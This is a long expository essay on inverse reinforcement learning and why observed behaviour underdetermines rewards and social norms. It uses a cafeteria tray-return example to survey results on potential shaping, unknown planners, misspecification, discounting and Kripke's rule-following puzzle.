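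The first row of the table becomes the second if h is 1.11 for facing the tray and 0 elsewhere. This adds 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 to the reward for leaving the tray, which cancels the penalty, and subtracts 1.11 from the reward for the coffee that follows.

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that rewards with the same policy can differ only in this way, as long as the transition law and discount factor are the same. In the corresponding result for IRL, Cao and colleagues show that whatever value V we assign to each situation, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. We therefore can't tell from the policy alone which situations a person would like to be in. If every V is zero, for example, the reward is the logarithm of the choice probability, here −0.31 for returning a tray and −1.31 for leaving it. This reward describes a diner who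 considers only the present moment, and it fits the record as well as the other two.

A visitor can therefore describe a rule against leaving trays as a dislike of what follows when someone leaves one. That could be the sight of the tray, an angry look from the next table or a guilty conscience.

### When a cleaner removes the trays

Suppose the manager hires a cleaner who takes away any abandoned tray at once. Leaving a tray now leads to coffee at a clear table, so the second bracket in the equation disappears and the log-odds depend only on the act. Diners who follow the rule still return 73% of their trays, while those who minded the sight of abandoned trays no longer have a reason to return theirs rather than leave them, and so return 50%. Rawat and Rust point out that, in general, rewards that predict the same behaviour under one transition law can predict different behaviour under another.

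A visitor who can watch the cafeteria before and after the change can use the two rates to tell the explanations apart. A fall to 62% would mean log-odds of about 0.5 for the act. The remaining 0.5 would come from the sight, so diners would have to dislike the sight by 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

This calculation assumes that diners know what the cleaner will do. If they were mistaken, their behaviour could again be explained by either their beliefs or their values. It also assumes that the cleaner changes nothing else that matters to them. Some diners may return their trays to spare the cleaner work, a reason they did not have before. Others may take the cleaner's arrival as a sign that nobody expects them to return trays any more. On Bicchieri's account that would weaken the norm itself, so even a fall to 50% would not prove that diners had only minded the mess.

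A rate that stays at 73% is also ambiguous. It shows that diners value the act, but not how much of that value comes from taste, V(*a*), and how much from the norm, γN(*a*).

### Two environments and several people

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of the cleaner test. An observer sees the policies of two agents that have the same rewards but different transition laws or discount factors. Each policy narrows the possible rewards to a set, and the true rewards must lie in both sets. If the two environments differ enough to meet a precise condition that the paper calls "value-distinguishing", any two reward functions that lie in both sets differ only by a constant. Behaviour cannot narrow the rewards further, because adding a constant to every reward never changes what an agent does.

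*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) expresses such a condition as a test on a matrix. The unknowns are the 2|S| values of the situations across both environments. The matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it supplies that many independent equations.

The cafeteria with and without the cleaner fails this test. It has three situations and therefore six unknowns, so it needs five independent equations, but it has only four situation-action pairs. Making every lunch 0.9 better and every coffee 1 worse would not change any choice in either environment. This doesn't affect the answer to the visitor's question, because the difference between returning and leaving a tray stays the same, as does the difference between the two coffees. Separating a rule about an act from a preference about its outcome can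 therefore be easier than identifying the whole reward function.

The visitor can also tell the rule from the dislike by comparing diners with different discount factors. Suppose some diners care half as much about the next step, so that their β is 0.45. If they follow the rule, they still return 73% of their trays. If they only dislike the sight, the log-odds fall to 0.45 × 1.11 = 0.5, and they return 62%. The visitor has to know both discount factors, though, and inferring them from choices requires further assumptions.

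The two environments must also differ enough to produce a detectable difference in behaviour. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the rewards. If the cleaner immediately removed only 5% of trays, the rule would predict that 73% of diners return theirs, and dislike of the sight would predict 72%. Detecting that difference reliably would take many thousands of observations.

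If the two environments contain different people, the method has to assume that they have the same rewards. This is awkward for the study of norms because, on Tan and Ong's account, members of a group share only norms, not desires. If office workers eat in the cafeteria with a cleaner and students eat in the one without, a difference in their tastes could be mistaken for evidence about whether diners value an act or its outcome. Observing the same diners with and without a cleaner is safer.

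### Environments that the observer designs

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. They distinguish experimental unidentifiability, which further experiments can remove, from representational unidentifiability, which no experiment can remove. Representational unidentifiability arises because adding a constant to all rewards or measuring them in other units doesn't change what a perfectly optimal agent does. It also arises because an agent who is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, so the observer can never rule out indifference.

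In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or may also like a square y that lies on the way. Its behaviour in a maze with different walls can show that it values y too. Its behaviour in another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

If the observer has complete control over the transition law, a short procedure finds the reward of every situation:

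1. Put the situations in pairs and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. The preferred situations go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. In each remaining situation, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds of the gamble until the two options are about equally good.

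The observer can test all of a round's pairs or gambles in one environment, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. With eight situations, the observer needs three rounds to find the best and three to find the worst. In seven more rounds, the observer can place each of the other situations to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Few researchers have such control. Amin and Singh ran a more realistic simulation in which the observer could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes with many settings of a standard IRL method. With any single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was at least 5.

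The procedure has a deeper limitation for norms, because its rewards depend only on the situation the agent is in. The model can represent a diner who dislikes messy tables but not one who objects to the act of leaving a tray behind. One could add "having left one's tray" to the list of situations, but the observer would then need to put people who had in fact returned their trays in that situation.

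Other methods also assume that the reward depends on the situation alone. In adversarial IRL, one algorithm imitates a person while another tries to tell the imitation from the original, and training them against each other produces an estimate of the reward. Kang shows that this method recovers a reward that remains valid in new environments only under several conditions, including this assumption. For a visitor looking for norms, the assumption excludes every rule about acts before any behaviour has been examined.

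### Assuming part of the reward

Economists usually stay in one environment and assume that they know the reward of one action in each situation, which they call the anchor action. This adds |S| known numbers, exactly as many as were missing. Kang sets out how to calculate the rest when the anchor is worth 0:

1. The log-odds of each action against the anchor give the differences in Q.
2. For the anchor *a*₀, the model's equations reduce to V(*s*) = −ln π(*a*₀|*s*) + β Σ p(*s′*|*s*, *a*₀) V(*s′*). There is one such equation for each situation, and the values V are the only unknowns.
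3. With V known, step 1 gives every Q, and subtracting the discounted value of what comes next leaves the reward.

In the cafeteria, suppose that diners can stay for coffee or go after lunch, and that the next lunch follows in both cases. The visitor assumes that returning a tray is worth 0 and that going is worth 0 with or without a tray on the table. Half of the diners with a clear table stay for coffee, but only a quarter of those with a tray do. By step 2, a clear table is then worth −ln 0.5 + ln 0.75, or about 0.41, more than one with a tray. Discounted by one step, this difference accounts for 0.36 of the log-odds of 1 for returning the tray, and the other 0.64 is a penalty on leaving it. If diners had stayed for coffee equally often in both cases, the whole 1 would have been a penalty on leaving the tray.

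So what diners do after leaving a tray is evidence about why they usually return it, but only if the anchor is right. Suppose diners who walk away keep thinking about the mess, and this bothers them as much as staying near it would. They would then stay for coffee equally often whether or not they had returned the tray, and the visitor would mistake their dislike of mess for a rule.

Researchers disagree about how strong an assumption the anchor is. Kang calls it a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still make false predictions about a new environment. Kang's description is fair if the only aim is to fit behaviour in one environment, but the visitor needs the anchor to be true to find out whether diners follow a rule.

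Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get nothing more from a story once they give up on it. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the anchor can also be a known average of the rewards in each situation, with fixed weights on the actions. Separate data on rewards might supply such an average where no single action has an obvious value.

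Knowing the form of the reward function can also make it possible to identify the reward from behaviour. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, and only the weights are unknown. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which behaviour determines the reward exactly. Without constraints on behaviour, this condition reduces to requiring that no combination of the features has the form of potential shaping.

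For the diners, the natural features are "leaves the tray" and "faces a tray over coffee". Either feature alone meets the condition, but the two together fail it, because 0.9 times the first minus the second is potential shaping. The visitor can therefore measure the strength of a rule if they assume that nobody minds the sight of a tray, or the dislike of that sight if they assume that there is no rule.

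More data do not reveal the division between act and sight. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that for rewards of this form, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observed sequences. But their measure of error excludes combinations of features that leave behaviour unchanged, so the error can approach zero while the division remains unknown.

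### Predictions that survive

Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Van der Laan and colleagues show that comparisons between two policies are among them, as long as the transition law and discount factor do not change. One can even use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as if it were the reward. For the diners, this gives −0.31 for returning a tray and −1.31 for leaving it. Always returning the tray is therefore worth 1 more per lunch than always leaving it, the same difference as under the rule or the dislike of the sight.

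The visitor can also predict what diners will do when an option disappears, without knowing why anyone returns a tray. Suppose that 50% of diners take their trays to the station, 30% use a trolley that also keeps the table clear, and 20% leave them on the table. If the manager removes the trolley, the ratio between the other two options stays at 50 to 20, so 71% of diners use the station. This prediction assumes that removing an option doesn't change the rewards of the others, which would be false for a rule such as "never choose the least considerate option".

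Predictions generally do not hold under a new transition law or discount factor. For cases where such predictions must still be made, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest considering every reward function that fits the behaviour and choosing the answer whose worst possible error is smallest. Most methods instead pick one reward function that fits and treat it as true.

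If the visitor assumes that diners like neither leaving trays nor looking at them, the visitor can forecast that the return rate with the cleaner will be between 50% and 73%. A forecast of 62% can therefore be wrong by at most about 12 percentage points. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case error the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given use. The same record of lunches has an uninformativeness of zero for predicting what happens without the trolley. If the visitor allowed that some diners might enjoy leaving trays or looking at them, the data would put no useful limit on the effect of the cleaner.

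### Norms as constraints

So far, breaking a norm has carried a penalty that diners can choose to accept. One can also model a norm as a constraint, so that diners do what they like best within the limits it sets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study agents who maximise their reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity below a limit.

For the diners in the earlier example, the walk lowers the log-odds of returning a tray by 0.61, so without a norm they would leave 65% of their trays. Suppose a norm allows them to leave no more than 20%, and they consider each lunch separately. They will leave the full 20%. As before, a penalty of 2.0 for leaving a tray would have the same effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when people's choices follow the logit model, a constraint in any one environment is equivalent to a penalty of the right size.

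The two differ when the temptation changes. In the table, the manager first moves the station further away and then offers a free biscuit to everyone who returns a tray.

| Cafeteria | Log-odds of returning without the norm | Returned with a penalty of 2.0 | Returned with a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.61 | 80% | 80% |
| Station further away | −1.61 | 60% | 80% |
| Free biscuit | 2.00 | 98% | 88% |

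Under the limit, the rate stays the same as long as diners want to leave more trays than the norm allows. Once the biscuit makes them want to leave only 12%, the limit has no effect. Under the penalty, the rate changes whenever leaving a tray becomes more or less attractive. The visitor can therefore distinguish the two by changing how attractive it is to leave a tray, provided the norm itself stays the same.

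Differences between diners can serve the same purpose. If people who sit near the station and people who sit far away all leave exactly 20% of their trays, they are probably subject to a common limit. A common penalty would shift everyone's log-odds of returning a tray by the same amount, so their return rates would still differ.

A constraint also hides how much people want something. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent values one option 2 more than another and would choose it 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%. An observer who overlooks the constraint concludes that the difference in value is 1.10. Even knowing about the constraint, the observer can infer only that the difference is *at least* 1.10, since an agent with a stronger preference would also choose the option 75% of the time. This ambiguity is in addition to the usual one from potential shaping.

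This matters when the constraint is removed. Suppose the cafeteria announces that diners no longer need to return their trays, and everyone believes it. The diners who had kept to the limit of 20% now return 35% of their trays. A visitor who had modelled their behaviour with a single reward function that included the penalty would still predict that they return 80%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that predictions are reliable for all nearby transition laws and for every possible limit only if the data identify the reward up to a constant.

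An absolute prohibition is easier to recognise in principle. In the logit model, every finite penalty leaves some chance of a breach, so an absence of breaches in unlimited data would rule out a finite penalty. In practice, a large penalty is hard to distinguish from a prohibition. If the log-odds of returning a tray were 10, diners would leave about one tray in 22,000, and a visitor might never see one left.

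Most everyday norms are also not quotas. People learn that they should return their trays, not that they may leave one in five on the table. A limit on a total better fits rules about sharing, such as not taking more than one's portion of a common supply. The tray norm seems more naturally described as a prohibition that diners sometimes break or a penalty they sometimes accept, but the record from one cafeteria is not enough to distinguish these from a limit.

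Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the observer knows the constraint and wants to find the reward. They contrast this with Malik and colleagues (2021), who take the reward as known and infer the constraint. The visitor knows neither what the diners want nor what the norm allows. In a single environment, diners who strongly want to leave their trays but face a strict limit can produce the same 80% as diners who want to less strongly and face a mild penalty.

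## When the agent's rationality is also unknown

The calculations for sequences of actions assumed that the planner, which turns a diner's rewards into a policy, followed the logit model. But a diner may absent-mindedly leave a tray on the table, or return it out of habit. If the visitor doesn't know how well diners pursue what they want, a tray left on the table could reflect what the diner wanted or a mistake.

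Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem. They assume that the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any visitor knows. The observer must then split the policy π into a planner *p* and a reward function R that together produce it:

*p*(R) = π

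Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. They prove it with a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

They also describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For a diner who returns the tray at every lunch, these are:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the diner |
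|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the tray whatever the reward | 0 for both actions | wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for returning, 0 for leaving | wants to do exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for returning, 0 for leaving | always does what they most dislike |

More lunches don't help the visitor choose between these explanations. Suppose the visitor starts out thinking that diners are equally likely to prefer returning or leaving trays, and that there is a 95% chance that they always do what they prefer and a 5% chance that they always do the opposite. After seeing a diner return a tray, the visitor should be 95% sure that the diner prefers returning it. A thousand more lunches with the same result would leave that figure at 95%, because both explanations predict every result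 and the figure comes entirely from the visitor's initial opinion about planners.

New environments don't necessarily help either. When a cleaner removed abandoned trays, the visitor could tell whether diners were following a rule or just disliked mess, because the visitor knew their planner. If the planner is unknown, a fall in the return rate might mean that diners had only minded the mess, or that the cleaner's presence makes them forgetful.

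Armstrong and Mindermann also ask what happens if someone acts on the diner's behalf without knowing the reward. They measure the harm by regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could earn. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that every policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some possible reward function.

For example, suppose an assistant decides whether to return a diner's tray, and each action is worth between −1 and 1 to the diner. The worst regret is 2, which occurs when the assistant takes an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. The assistant can limit the expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other policy guarantees less.

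### Whether simplicity helps

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists often prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this principle, known as Occam's razor, would rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). An observer who prefers simplicity might halve a pair's probability for each extra bit of program length.

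By this measure, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Adding a few instructions to the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy turns it into a program for the indifferent pair. The added instructions apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, build a planner that always produces this policy, and pair that planner with a reward of zero. Similar additions produce the other two degenerate pairs.

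One can also reverse the sign of the reward in any pair and change the planner to reverse it back. The new pair describes a person with the opposite wishes who behaves exactly the same way.

How many bits these steps add depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the pair we think is right and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language "*c*-reasonable" if the steps never add more than *c* bits. For such a language, they prove that each degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest pair that fits, and that every pair is within *c* bits of its reversed version. But they leave how small *c* must be to intuition, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

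The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires that a sensible pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They argue that a sensible pair must specify the size of every bias. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive a sensible pair from behaviour.

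These arguments suggest that a sensible pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest description of the behaviour, which may also be very long. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a diner's behaviour computes what the diner wants and then applies the diner's biases. The sensible pair would then be about as short as any other, and the theorem allows this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks, such as how far each action falls short of the best one. But the shortest program that produces a behaviour may also calculate things that the behaviour doesn't show.

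The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because its length is within *c* bits of the sensible pair's, however short that pair is. But if each extra bit halves the probability, even a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to one. The theorem does not establish which pair is shorter, so a simplicity rule could strongly favour the right pair or its opposite, depending on the language.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but would allow mixtures, such as a diner who is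 indifferent on some days and greedy on others.

### The same behaviour with and without a norm

Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss social norms, so what follows is an application of their argument and not one of their results. Suppose a diner returns the tray at every lunch, although walking to the station is a nuisance. The visitor could describe this in at least three ways:

- **A norm in the reward.** Leaving the tray saves effort worth 0.61, but breaking the norm costs 2.0. The diner compares the two and returns the tray.
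- **A norm in the planner.** The reward includes only the effort. But the norm removes leaving the tray from the options the diner considers, as in Sen's model.
- **A habit.** The reward again includes only the effort, and the diner does whatever they did the day before. There is no norm.

The earlier test for separating a penalty from a limit, which was to move the station further away, relied on the diners' choices following the logit model. If the planner can be anything, the visitor can explain why a diner stops returning trays after the move by supposing that the diner's habit depended on the old route, or that the diner now considers an option they used to ignore.

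A wrong assumption about which options people consider can also distort estimates of what they want. Suppose half the diners never think of leaving their trays and the other half return them 60% of the time, so that 80% of all trays come back. A visitor who assumes that everyone considers both options will infer log-odds of 1.39 for returning a tray, but the log-odds are 0.41 for the diners who do consider both. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports, in a review of related research, that Freedman and colleagues found that such mistakes can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

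The complete policy would still reveal something about norms, because it would include what diners do after they see others leave their trays, or after they learn that nobody minds. If they then stop returning their own trays, their behaviour depends on what others do or expect, as Bicchieri's account requires. The observer would not know whether they stop because their preferences are conditional or because they automatically copy what they see, but a researcher who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to know.

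The question does matter to someone who wants to help the diners get what they want. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction. Someone taking the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" attributes beliefs and desires to an object to predict it, whereas the post is about attributing preferences to people to satisfy them.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

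Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, where "normative" refers to standards of rationality and not to social norms. In the cafeteria, one such assumption might be that people who walk out, stop and come back for their tray had forgotten it. The visitor could then treat walking out without the tray as a mistake and coming back for it as evidence of what they wanted.

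One reply is that people make judgements like this all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but think people agree because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Sharing these assumptions is convenient, but they may still be false. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people agree less than one might expect. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such disagreement is a particular problem for the visitor, who is in a foreign country and might see forgetfulness where a local would see contempt.

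An observer who asks diners whether they forgot their trays still needs assumptions, because their answers are already part of the complete policy and the observer has to decide whether to believe them.

How a person reaches a decision can provide evidence that their policy lacks. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would stay in either way, but if Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her decision used the cards or Bob's behaviour. To do this, we would need to know what the program's variables represent or, for a human, what the brain activity represents.

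Observers can also learn about biases if they assume that only certain kinds exist. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

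In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a model to imitate the person's planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. This sometimes led to better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But to make the planner learnable, they had to replace exact planning with an approximation, which reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias improved it. They recommend combining learning with knowledge of human biases.

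People who are still learning what is best for them pose a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average performance eventually matches that of the best policy. In general, such a learner's behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. If a newcomer tries both options and settles on always returning the tray, the visitor learns that returning it is better for the newcomer, but not by how much. If newcomers followed the logit model, the visitor could also learn the size of the difference, because newcomers would make worse mistakes less often. But to follow the model exactly, they would already have to know the value of each action.

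### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any assumption about the planner will be partly wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate study this for the most commonly used models, including those based on the logit model.

They find that a wrong assumption about the amount of randomness does little harm. Suppose the visitor thinks that diners choose twice as consistently as they do. The visitor then infers a difference in value of 0.69 from the log-odds of 1.39, half the true figure, and underestimates every other difference by half too, but still ranks the diners' possible policies correctly. Comparisons between groups are less reliable, because a group that chooses more randomly could seem to have a weaker norm.

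Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition law can do much more harm. In the earlier example where diners had coffee after lunch, 73% returned their trays, which means log-odds of 1. If the visitor assumes a discount factor of 0.90, rewards of 89 for leaving a tray and −100 for having coffee opposite it fit the data, because

0.90 × 100 − 89 = 1

But if the diners' true discount factor is 0.88, the same rewards imply that they prefer to *leave* their trays:

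0.88 × 100 − 89 = −1

The visitor has found a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly but would lead these diners to do the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that such errors are possible for a wide range of planners. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that the error can reach 0.5 however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. They prove the same result when the assumed transition law is wrong, however small the discrepancy.

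These theorems are about the worst case. My example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel out, and a visitor who assumed that nobody feels so strongly about trays would not choose them. Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, but Skalse and Abate's proof of this relies on people who are almost indifferent. If 50.1% of diners return their trays and the visitor records 49.9%, the visitor gets the direction of the diners' preference wrong, but the preference is so weak that the error hardly matters.

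Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that small biases chosen to do the most damage can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they show that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models guarantee better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that this result requires a single best-fitting reward, which observers rarely have, and a mathematical condition that Hong and colleagues do not show is typical. They also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still favour very different behaviour.

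The disagreement is partly about which rewards an observer should consider. If the visitor can rule out extreme rewards in advance, a roughly correct planner may be good enough. But ruling them out requires another assumption about what people want, which the visitor can't get from the tray counts.

### When people's plans change over time

The planners so far have used a constant discount factor, so each further step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. Many behavioural scientists think *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. A reward *t* steps away then has a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), which falls quickly at first and more slowly later. As a result, people may change their minds as an event approaches.

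Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for a cost of 1, then exercise for a cost of 16, and finally enjoy a benefit of 30. With *k* = 1, the value of the whole plan at the start is

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This is better than going home, which is worth 0. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

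Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naive* person doesn't foresee the change of mind, so they buy the membership but go home. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and goes home without buying. The observer therefore has to make assumptions about self-knowledge as well as discounting.

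Even an observer who gets both right can't fully identify the reward. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people leaves an ambiguity similar to potential shaping. This matters if the observer wants to know what the person would do, or ought to do, if they discounted differently. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, some rewards fit the observed behaviour equally well but favour different behaviour once the relative weight of the next step changes.

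Discounting can also hide the strength of a norm. In this example, walking to the station immediately lowers a diner's utility by 1, and each diner feels satisfied afterwards at having followed the norm. Dana and Eli differ in how much they value this satisfaction and in whether they have a *present bias*, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate.

| | Satisfaction | Weight on anything later | Log-odds at the end of lunch | Trays returned |
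|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1.8 | 0.5 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | 48% |
| Eli | 0.9 | 1 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | 48% |

The norm matters twice as much to Dana as to Eli, but the two behave identically. They would differ if they had to make a binding decision at breakfast about whether to return their trays. Both the walk and the satisfaction would then be in the future, so Dana's log-odds would be 0.5 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.4, and she would commit to returning her tray 60% of the time. Eli's rate would stay at 48%.

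Records of behaviour seldom include decisions at two such times. Rawat and Rust point out that choices do not reveal rewards, discounting and beliefs together unless the researcher adds restrictions. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that exclusion restrictions usually identify the discount factors of sophisticated people with present bias, but that precise estimates are difficult because the restrictions capture changes of mind poorly. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtains a more positive result for sophisticated people who face a final deadline. How their choices change over time identifies their present bias, ordinary discount factor and utilities.

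*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows how much such results can depend on what the researcher assumes about the random part of utility. It studies people who can complete a task at any time before a deadline, when the net benefit of completing it varies randomly from day to day. Suppose diners may take their trays back to the office as long as they return them by Friday, and those who still have a tray become more likely to return it as Friday approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that this apparent procrastination fits any degree of present bias, including none, if the researcher can freely choose how the benefit varies. The visitor therefore can't tell whether diners keep putting off something they think they should do or are just waiting for a convenient day.

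## Working out which rule people follow

Suppose a local tells the visitor that the cafeteria has a norm about trays but doesn't say what it is. The visitor has watched 500 diners, all at weekday lunches with no more than 200 people in the room, and every diner took their tray to the station. Their rule may be "return your tray", "return your tray on weekdays" or "return your tray unless more than 200 people are in the room". These rules require the same behaviour in every case the visitor has seen and differ only in other cases.

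If ten kinds of situation have not yet come up, and a rule could either require or not require diners to return their trays in each, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit the record equally well, and observing more weekday lunches would not eliminate any of them.

### Plus and quus

The best-known version of this problem, from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses it in detail. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's earlier sums fit both functions. If they meant quus, the answer that agrees with their past use is 5.

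The person might reply that they learned a general instruction for adding, but Kripke's sceptic can give the words of that instruction an odd interpretation too. The sceptic grants complete knowledge of the person's mind and behaviour, and still concludes that there is no fact about which function they meant. The visitor's difficulty depends only on the weaker point that past conduct fits more than one rule.

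In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom makes a similar argument against theories that equate a norm with a regularity in behaviour. Any run of behaviour fits many regularities, so whatever a person does next will continue some and break others. A diner who leaves a tray on Saturday breaks the pattern "always returns trays" but continues "returns trays on weekdays". Unless the theory specifies which regularity is the norm, it can't count anything the diner does as a mistake. Brandom doesn't think punishment shows which regularity is the norm, because people can punish someone wrongly.

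One reply is that a person's rule depends on what they are disposed to do as well as on what they have done. Someone who means plus would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, and diners who follow "return your tray on weekdays" would leave their trays on a Saturday. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too large for any brain to add. This limit matters less for trays, because a cafeteria holds a limited number of people.

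Mistakes make it harder to identify the rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine the rule, Smith is following a strange rule correctly instead of adding badly. Similarly, suppose diners would leave their trays behind in a packed room. Their rule may have an exception for crowds, or they may be breaking a rule without one because they can't get through. Even a visitor who knew what diners would do in every situation would still have to decide which of their actions were breaches.

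Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we count only what people would do in normal conditions, when they are rested, sober and clear-headed. One objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that these conditions would have to rule out every strange function the person might mean, and it is hard to see how they could without mentioning the function the person does mean. The same difficulty arises in the cafeteria, where a visitor who sets aside packed rooms as abnormal has already assumed that the rule has no exception for crowds.

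David Lewis gave a different answer in 1983. He argued that addition is more natural to intend because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while "quadding" means doing something different. Critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about their past behaviour is simplest. That objection concerns how people know their own rules, but the visitor has to infer someone else's, so a preference for simple rules seems reasonable. Although simplicity couldn't separate sensible planners from degenerate ones, it favours "return your tray" over the same rule with an exception for Saturdays. But it may favour the wrong rule, because real rules often have exceptions. For example, the cafeteria may have extra staff who clear the tables on Saturdays.

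### A list, a prior and a likelihood

Computer scientists who design systems to learn norms usually deal with the endless supply of possible rules by fixing a list in advance. In Bayesian norm inference, the observer then takes four steps:

1. List the candidate rules, along with the possibility that there is no norm.
2. Give each candidate a prior, the probability it has before any observations. Simpler or more familiar rules may get higher priors.
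3. Work out each candidate's likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if that candidate were true.
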